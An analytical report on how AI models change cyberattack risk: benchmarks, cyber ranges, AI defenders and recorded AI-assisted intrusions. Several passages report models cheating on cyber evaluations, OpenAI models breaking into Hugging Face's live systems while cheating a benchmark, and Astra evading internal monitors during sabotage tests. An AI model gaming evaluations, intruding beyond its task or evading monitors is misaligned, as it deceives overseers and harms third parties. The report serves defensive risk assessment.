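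GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates that cybercrime already does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. More ordinary crime against ordinary victims could raise that by 20%, adding $100 billion a year, as much as the blackout in GovAI's grid scenario. An assessor who applies a large discount to attacks on banks and power grids may be right about those targets but still miss most of the harm.

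### When both sides invest more

AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and Lohn concluded in 2025 that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer about which side it favours. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, took up a narrower question: what happens when both sides increase their efforts together? In one of their models, a system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and any flaw the defender finds is no longer a zero-day. On average the attacker ends up with this many zero-days:

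A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them with equal effort. If each finds two, the attacker has an average of 1.6 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If each finds five, the average is 2.5. It falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because they rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker knows about.

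Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can guard the whole border. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. They doubt this is possible in missile defence because interceptors would get in each other's way, so adding missiles on both sides would probably keep favouring the attacker.

The model is encouraging for well-funded defenders, but they have to find nearly every flaw. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 990, the attacker still has 9.9 zero-days on average, and one may be enough. A defender can be far past the point where extra effort starts to help and still have no good reason to claim that attackers cannot get in.

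Two of the model's assumptions also matter for AI. The first is that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours the defender. The second is that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would clearly have the advantage in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones. In practice, finding a flaw is not enough, because it stays open until somebody installs the fix.

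*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of offensive AI increases insecurity with how much one more unit of defensive AI reduces it. Defenders may start with the advantage, but it can shrink as they invest more, because in this model the attacker's AI also erodes the defender's AI, and a larger investment leaves more to erode. The comparison measures the effect of the next unit spent, not who wins overall, so it isn't an argument for spending less on defence.

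All of this assumes that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's result to organisations that lag behind in security, and warns that others may not invest as leading technology companies routinely do. In the ten-flaw example, suppose the defender still finds five flaws, but better tools let the attacker find ten instead of five. The attacker's zero-days double from 2.5 to 5, although the target is as well defended as before.

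## Finding unknown flaws in well-maintained software

In the ten-flaw example, better tools doubled the attacker's supply of zero-days. Real supplies used to be small because they depended on a few people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of a programme to secure widely used software, explains that many flaws go unnoticed for years because finding and exploiting them takes skills few security experts have. Flaws are especially hard to find in popular browsers and operating systems because developers and outside experts have already removed most of the easy mistakes. Attackers must also turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* says this step has always slowed them down.

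This scarcity supported much of the discount. A bank could assume that few attackers had a zero-day, and that those few would save it for their most valuable targets. Zero-days were mainly a worry for organisations that interested a foreign intelligence service. The assumption depended on the cost of expert labour, which the bank could not control and which AI models sharply reduced in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

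Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model a program's source code, an isolated computer and a short request to find a vulnerability, then left it to work alone. The model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

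Mythos Preview improved on earlier models much more at building exploits than at finding flaws. The researchers ran it and two older models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. The older models each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595. The older models never reached the highest level, where an attacker takes full control of the program, while Mythos Preview reached it ten times, all against fully patched software. The gap was wider on a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, built two working exploits for them in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview built 181.

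Ten takeovers in 7,000 runs, or about one in 700, would be a poor return on an expert's time but is much less discouraging when runs are cheap. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. A criminal gang with $1 million, the budget of RAND's third class of attacker, could pay for fifty such searches. The gang might not need many experts either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning.

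In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine. The kernel's layered protections stopped it from turning any of them into a working remote exploit in several thousand scans. It gained full control only when it started with an ordinary user account on the machine and combined two to four flaws. On FreeBSD, another operating system, it built an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of a server, because the protections that would normally have prevented this did not cover the flawed code.

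Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack tedious from those that put a hard barrier in its way. Models can do tedious work quickly and in parallel, so the first kind may become much weaker, while hard barriers should keep more of their value. An assessor who lowers a risk estimate because of "layered defences" therefore needs to know which kind of protection the layers provide. If they mostly slow the attacker down, the justified discount will shrink as computing gets cheaper.

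### Project Glasswing's findings

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reported that Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical.

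Outsiders have questioned these figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the programs' maintainers, using Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger also listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. The developer of curl, a tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Garrity, who works for a security company, still considers AI very useful for finding flaws.

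The model does overrate flaws, but Anthropic's reviewers had already cut its count of serious ones by more than a third. If only about half of the flaws it rated serious really are, thousands remain. The difference between 3,000 and 4,000 hardly matters to an attacker who needs one usable flaw in the right program.

The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a different objection in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. In Anthropic's own crash tests, Mythos Preview had a clear advantage over the company's older models, but only about a twofold one at the lower levels. Anthropic also acknowledges that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws. If Schneier is right, the discount is harder to justify,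 because everyone can now find more flaws, not just Anthropic's chosen partners.

Public records provide a check independent of Anthropic's ledger. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux, published each month. The July 2026 total was around 2,500, about five times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Part of the rise may come from more people looking, but many serious flaws had still been present in some of the best-maintained software in the world. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders were still a long way from the point where attackers run out of zero-days. How quickly software owners fix the flaws they find is a separate problem.

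### ExploitBench

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, allows a more direct comparison between models. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the fix for it, so the benchmark tests exploit-building, not discovery. V8 runs with its ordinary protections but without the rest of the browser. For each flaw, the model earns partial credit for reaching intermediate stages and full credit for running code of its choice.

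The scores are easy to misread because they include partial credit. In July 2026 British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24%. Yet it did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged about 20. At that time, the 32% score was no use to an attacker who needed a finished exploit. But the arithmetic of attack chains suggests that a model that often gets partway may need only a modest improvement to start producing finished exploits.

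GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. The score combines five attempts at each flaw, so Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw but may have failed on some attempts. OpenAI suspects the score is too high because Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. Recall like this would help against a neglected computer that still has the old flaw, but not against an up-to-date one.

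OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved code execution much more often than GPT-5.6 and generated far less text, which makes each success cheaper. While working on these flaws, it also discovered two zero-days, which are flaws nobody had reported, and used them in its exploit chains. The zero-days are better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because it could not have memorised them.

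### Astra against a browser and an operating system

A JavaScript engine is only one part of a browser, so OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on complete, widely used products. It broke into a hardened browser after 41 hours. It also found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and, within 12 hours, had an exploit that took it from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

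In both tests Astra had source code, research tools and web access, and no live organisation was defending the target. The operating-system exploit works only for someone who already has an account on the machine, and the browser exploit works only if somebody opens the attacker's file.

Many companies keep their source code secret, which used to make flaws in their products harder to find. That secrecy may now protect a target less than it seems, so an assessor should give it little weight. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program operates from the finished product alone, using 262 challenges made from 19 privately written programs. Given four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 solved 68.7%. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in browsers and operating systems whose source code is secret.

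In Irregular's outside tests, Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. But neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6, assuming the same price per unit of text.

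Most people cannot use Astra the way these testers did. OpenAI says its published benchmark results reflect the access it gives defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default product. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI adds further filters and monitoring. Anthropic likewise reserves its strongest cyber abilities for vetted security professionals, who by October could apply to use Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. The case for discounting the threat from an ordinary criminal therefore depends partly on two companies' safeguards, which a bank cannot control any more than it could control the price of expert labour.

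### The model and the software around it

Test scores also depend on the software that testers build around a model. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) showed this by planting nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and testing a model small enough to run on a laptop. The full system, which combined the model with hand-built components, including conventional tools for spotting suspicious code and detecting crashes, found all nine. Without those components, the same model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to the right line of code for only two.

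The experiment was small, and the researchers present the result as a case study. They had tuned their components on the same nine flaws through five versions. The system relied almost entirely on conventional tools, so the perfect score is weak evidence of what the model could do in real software. But a reader who saw only "nine out of nine" would have credited the model.

Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a project that automatically searches for better software to put around a model. On a test of 89 computing tasks, publicly ranked systems using the same model had success rates from about 20% to 80%. In seven days on a large computing cluster, AgentFlow's search, using an open-weight model, found ten zero-days in a browser in real-world use. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, and two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox.

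A score for a model on its own is therefore the minimum an attacker could achieve with it. Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 with the testers' tools and in the testers' time, but anyone who downloads the model can keep trying with better tools. The model matters too. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the same simple search tools it had used with earlier models, so most of the jump from two Firefox exploits to 181 presumably came from the model itself. An assessor who wants to know whether a target is still hardened has to consider the best combination of model and tools the attacker could assemble.

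### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

All the flaws described so far were mistakes in particular programs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematical methods that keep data secret and prove who sent it. These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are newer and use different mathematics.

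Neither company named the affected methods or explained how it found the weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check the reassurance. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice that day described a "significant threat" to the cryptography that guards sensitive data. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

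These accounts are compatible if the weaknesses mean an attack would take far fewer resources than experts had thought, but still too many to be practical. In that case, the word "immediate" will go out of date first. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to post-quantum methods from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they don't want to rely on the reassurance for long.

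Models had already contributed to research of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

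A weakness in something many products depend on is worse than a flaw in one product because good engineering does not protect against it. If one browser has a flaw, its developer can issue an update, and people who use other browsers are not exposed. A flaw in a shared software library can affect many products. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The library's developers could still fix it by correcting their code. But if the mathematics behind a cryptographic method is weak, every program that uses the method is weak too, even if it uses it correctly. Organisations that exchange data then have to move to a new method together, and an attacker who recorded their old messages may still be able to read them.

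Finding unknown flaws also breaks the assumption that defences fail independently. Suppose a bank has four defences and an attacker gets past each one 10% of the time. If the defences are independent, the attacker gets past all four once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that three of them, such as staff logins, encrypted connections and software update signatures, rely on the same cryptographic method, and that there is a 1% chance the attacker can break it. The chance of getting past all four rises to about one in 900, eleven times higher. An assessor who treated the four defences as independent would miss this increase.

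### From an exploit to a break-in

In one test, Carlini and colleagues worked with Mythos Preview to combine several browser and operating-system exploits into a single web page. The page would have given an attacker control of the core of the operating system on any visitor's computer. If a bank employee visited it, the attacker would control only that employee's computer. The attacker would still have to find the payment system, gain the authority to use it, understand how the bank approves transfers and avoid being noticed by the people monitoring the network. None of the tests in which models found flaws measured those abilities.

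Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound", because in the campaigns seen so far, people using AI had mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. This conclusion describes what attackers have done more accurately than it describes what models can do. Epoch AI notes that in July, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark chained at least three previously unknown flaws and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

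A hypothetical attack chain shows roughly how much of the discount this puts at risk. Suppose an attack has ten steps. Nine of them work 70% of the time, and the tenth requires a zero-day that the attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining. About one attack in 2,500 succeeds. If a model raises the chance of obtaining the zero-day to 50%, about one in 50 succeeds. The attack is then fifty times as likely to work, but it still fails 98% of the time, mostly because of the other nine steps.

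## Attacking whole networks, with and without defenders

Cyber ranges test whether an attacker with a working exploit can carry out the rest of an attack. The attacker faces a network of machines instead of a single program, and has to work out how the machines connect, use what it learns on one to reach the next, and recover from mistakes.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's 32-step corporate network, called The Last Ones, has four separate sections and about 20 machines. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can give credit for partial progress. The model starts inside the network, as if someone had already gained initial access for it. AISI estimated in its paper on its ranges that the attack would take a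 human expert about 14 hours, but gave a figure of 20 hours in later posts, so these estimates are rough.

A run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same budget, and AISI found that it reached 16 with 100 million. The best models were still making progress when they hit that limit. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so an attacker could easily afford a longer one.

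No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. The table shows how often models have done so since, always in ten attempts.

| Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, later testing | May 2026 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 |

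GPT-5.5's first result came about three weeks after Mythos Preview's. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by the summer, four closed models had completed the range and the strongest American models were reaching step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, but it completed the range once, which matters because it is an open-weight model that people can run without the developer's supervision.

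Ten attempts are too few to compare these models precisely, but the rise in under two years from fewer than two steps to complete attacks is far too large to be luck.

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could finish it. Both models got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before the control system, as The Decoder reported of GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking operational technology. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessor who had relied on the April result would have had to withdraw it a month later, although no new model had been announced.

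Later models have mostly become more reliable. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that AISI's assessment of Mythos 5 was essentially the same as its assessment of Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Astra improved more clearly on its predecessor, GPT-5.6. Irregular tested Astra on ten long scenarios in which a model has to plan an operation, adapt and recover from failures. Its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. On short network attack tasks, the success rate rose from 94% to 100%, so those tasks can't measure further improvement.

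Some of these scores may be too high. In July, AISI reported that it found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can get credit for a step without having the skill the step was meant to test. This is little comfort to defenders, though, because attackers also look for ways around intended obstacles.

### The cyber time horizon

Few ranges exist, and each takes a lot of work to build, so AISI measures the pace of progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks. It runs a model on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which the model would succeed at a given rate, usually 80%. This length is the model's cyber time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon was 16 minutes.

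In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the old rate and to more than an hour and a half at the new one.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. Epoch AI, which combined scores from several cyber tests into an index, placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

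The February estimate was fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and the research group METR's data on general software tasks gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The horizons of the newest models are much less certain, because AISI has few tasks difficult enough to test them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

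The data on how long the tasks take humans are also weak. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks. These problems affect the exact doubling time more than the direction of the trend.

Attacks used to need many hours of scarce expert labour, which was one reason for the discount. A long time horizon removes that reason, but it doesn't mean that a model could spend those hours undisturbed in a bank's network. AISI's tasks are separate puzzles in which mistakes have no consequences for the model.

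### Power and water systems

The most recent research on operational technology tested planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos, a cybersecurity company, gave ten models information about industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had them work out the steps needed to reach a stated objective. The models made 2,520 attempts in total to build a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, while three that Frenos considered to be at the frontier succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

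Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell which ones did well or whether the public can use them. It also ran the models with fairly simple software, and its co-founder Harry Thomas expects that better tools would have raised the scores.

A successful plan in this test did not open a valve or trip a breaker. The models also started with information that a real attacker might have to collect. Still, the results are relevant to GovAI's finding that groups who might attack the American power grid seemed to lack operational capacity, because planning is part of that capacity. Even if a model can supply the planning, an attacker still needs access, people and a way to act at many sites in the same week.

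Industrial operators find it harder to keep their defences current than operators of office networks do. Many are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt the service they provide. Sabin adds that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack might disrupt them. The usual formula for expected harm counts damage only from successful attacks, so it underestimates the harm to such targets, and lowering the assumed chance of success doesn't reduce the damage from failed attacks.

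### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it cannot test whether defenders would catch an attacker in time.

The Last Ones tests the other two claims behind "well defended" only in part. Because the model starts inside the network, the range doesn't test whether attackers can get through the outer boundary. The builders also planted weaknesses that form a complete route to the goal, and a real network may have no such route. The range does test some of the containment that could keep an intruder from doing lasting damage, since the model has to cross from one section of the network to another. But nobody shuts off a machine the model has taken over, and the test doesn't measure how well the victim would recover.

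Another difference, according to Mahmoud Ghanem, who worked on AISI's ranges, is that real corporate networks contain many false leads, and an attacker may chain several weaknesses together and get nowhere. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said he would probably first want to check a model's ability to avoid being caught by a monitoring system.

The missing penalty probably matters most, because it lets a model retry a failed step until it works. A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose each try at a step works with probability p, and each failed try has a probability q of getting the attacker expelled for good. An attacker who keeps retrying gets past the step with this probability:

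p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

For an attack with ten steps, the chance of success is that number multiplied by itself ten times. The table uses illustrative values.

| Chance that a failed try gets the attacker expelled | Attack succeeds if each try works 80% of the time | Attack succeeds if each try works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 61% | 90% |
| 50% | 31% | 77% |
| 100% | 11% | 60% |

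AISI's ranges correspond to the top row, apart from the limit on tokens. Both attackers look equally good there, although one of them would fail nine times in ten against defenders who noticed every mistake. So an attacker with a perfect score on an undefended range could still succeed much less often in a defended network.

The attacker in the right-hand column rarely fails, which gives defenders little to notice, so even detecting every failure stops only 40% of its attacks. Monitoring therefore loses much of its value as models become more reliable, even if they don't learn stealth, and the results from undefended ranges show that they are becoming more reliable. The calculation does leave out that successful steps can also set off alarms, which helps defenders.

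### Tests with defenders

Testers have begun to add some of the missing defences. The simplest is protective software. AISI's 23-step range, for example, had antivirus programs, and GPT-5.6 never finished it. But that range, like The Last Ones, had no person or program responding to the attack.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested models on several networks resembling those of real companies. The models exploited real flaws in web applications, made progress through internal networks and sometimes got past the protective software on individual machines. But their results varied greatly from one run to the next, and they struggled with the long series of steps after the first break-in. They also left warning signs when defences put them under pressure. An alert defender could have acted on those signs, but they wouldn't stop an attack on a network that nobody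 was monitoring.

Other researchers have tested AI defenders in ranges at three levels of realism, the highest of them military-grade. The defenders strengthened the network, watched for intrusions and responded during the attack. They held the attacking model's success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario, and stopped it completely in several. In some scenarios, a smaller specialised model that an organisation could run on its own computers defended as well as a leading model, and in one complex company network it detected the attacker ten times faster.

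This is the most direct evidence that active defence works against AI attackers, but the outcomes vary too widely to support a single discount. The discount could be very large where the attacker never succeeded, but it was less than twofold where the attacker succeeded 55% of the time, even if the attack would have been certain to work without a defender. An assessor who knows only that a bank uses AI to defend its network can't tell which result applies.

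The AI defenders may also have had an easier job than human defenders do. A company that disconnects a machine whenever something looks suspicious will stop more intruders, but it will also stop its own staff from working. Unless a test includes ordinary users and penalises false alarms, it can make aggressive defence look better than it would be in practice.

Tests with defenders have been slow to arrive. Ghanem says this is because the people who can build realistic ranges are busy defending real systems. Most existing ranges were training grounds for people and allow an artificially narrow set of actions. In February 2025, he described plans for ranges with realistic monitoring. In April 2026, AISI still described ranges with active monitoring and real-time response as future work, and by 25 November it had not announced any results from one on its blog.

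### Whether defended networks keep the discount

An optimistic reading of these results is that threat assessments can keep most of the discount they apply to defended networks. Models have become very good at attacking networks that nobody is watching, but they are much less reliable once someone responds. Even Astra evaded detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests. If an attack has several steps that each require evasion, and each evasion succeeds about half the time, the attack will usually fail. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and nobody was defending the browser and operating system that Astra broke into for OpenAI.

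On a more pessimistic reading, the tests lag behind the attackers. A model gains nothing by being quiet on an undefended range, so its noisy behaviour there is weak evidence of how well it could avoid attention if an attacker told it to. The AI defenders faced particular models with particular tools, and newer models have since appeared. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Those monitors examine a model's reasoning and actions, not traffic on a company network, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that a low evasion score in one set of tests shouldn't be taken as a fixed limit.

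The optimistic reading better fits the evidence for late 2026, at least for organisations that monitor their networks around the clock and can respond quickly. For an organisation with antivirus software and a small team working office hours, AISI's results from undefended networks may be the better guide outside those hours. Neither group can assume that defences will keep reducing the threat by the same amount, because the most relevant tests each examined only a few models at one point in time.

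A better experiment would run the same model against the same network, with and without competent defenders, and repeat this with each new generation of models. Suppose a model takes over the undefended network in 90% of attempts and the defended one in 5%, so the defenders cut its success rate eighteenfold. If the next model scores 100% and 6%, the defenders still cut the success rate about seventeenfold, even though the model is better at attacking. If it scores 100% and 50%, the reduction is only twofold, and assessments that rely on monitoring need revising for every network with similar defences.

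To be convincing, the test would have to start outside the network, tell the model to avoid detection and give it as many tokens as a serious attacker could buy. The defenders would also have to keep the network usable for its ordinary staff. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, so ten attempts would not be enough. At Opus 4.6's price of $85 a run, 300 attempts would cost around $25,000. Finding people to build and defend the network would be harder than covering that cost.

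## Recorded break-ins by people using AI

A recorded break-in is most useful for judging the discount when published accounts describe how well defended the victim was, what AI did, and what the attacker did when faced with a stronger defence. Few published cases include all three. A campaign against firewalls in early 2026 comes closest.

### Attackers who failed or moved on

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, the attacker was probably one person or a small group with low to medium skill, looking for money.

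The attacker used weak passwords to log in to firewalls whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker used AI to write tools, plan attacks and help organise stolen data, so a tiny operation worked at a scale that would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of staff credentials. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

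AWS reports that the attacker "simply moved on to softer targets" when sites were better defended. According to the attacker's own notes, attempts repeatedly failed because victims had installed updates, closed unneeded connections or were running versions without the relevant flaw. The attacker entered one network but did not breach its key systems, which the notes described as "well-protected".

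This is the clearest published case supporting the discount, but it has two limits. The attacker left because other victims were easier, so nobody learned how long the better-defended sites would have resisted a group that wanted to break into one particular bank. AWS also attributes the failures to the attacker's inability to build custom exploits, repair exploits that failed or improvise when a plan didn't work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview seven weeks after the campaign ended. With a model that good at building exploits, the same attacker might have had less reason to move on.

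In Mexico, an attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in a campaign against nine government agencies, but an ordinary login kept them out of a water utility's control systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attacker entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and then tried to reach those systems. According to TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks*, the attacker had no previous knowledge of such systems. AI made up for that by identifying the right target, but every attempt to log in failed. *AI in the Breach*, by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate, presents the case as an early example of someone using commercial AI to find and target operational technology.

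Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented a Chinese-speaking attacker who went after more than 460 targets in 2026. The attacker let an AI agent choose and attack some of these targets on its own. The agent found a few systems running outdated software with known flaws, but one lacked a setting the attack needed and others required a login. The attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems by exploiting different flaws by hand.

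Unit 42 says the agent failed by a narrow margin. The owners of the systems it failed to enter had not installed available fixes, so the failure is better evidence of the agent's weakness than of how well good defences work.

### Government targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as finding flaws, building exploits and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the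 human operator for two to ten minutes.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reports that in an extortion campaign earlier that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used AI against 17 organisations in a month. People were more involved in that campaign than in GTG-1002's operation, though Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* points out that GTG-1002's operation was not fully autonomous.

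Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions" by GTG-1002. If that means five, the group broke into one target in six. The other 25 may have escaped for reasons other than strong defences. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over ten days, so it may have interrupted attacks that would have succeeded. Claude also made extra work for the attackers by inventing results, including credentials that didn't work. Anthropic does not describe any victim's defences, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group broke into the best-defended organisations on its list or the worst.

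The victims included major technology companies and government agencies. These are valuable targets, and some presumably have good security. But a well-resourced state group could probably have broken into some of them without AI, and nobody knows how many.

The same problem affects GTG-20006, the main espionage case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic links this operator to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The targets included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that may have appeared only in the operator's plans or scouting.

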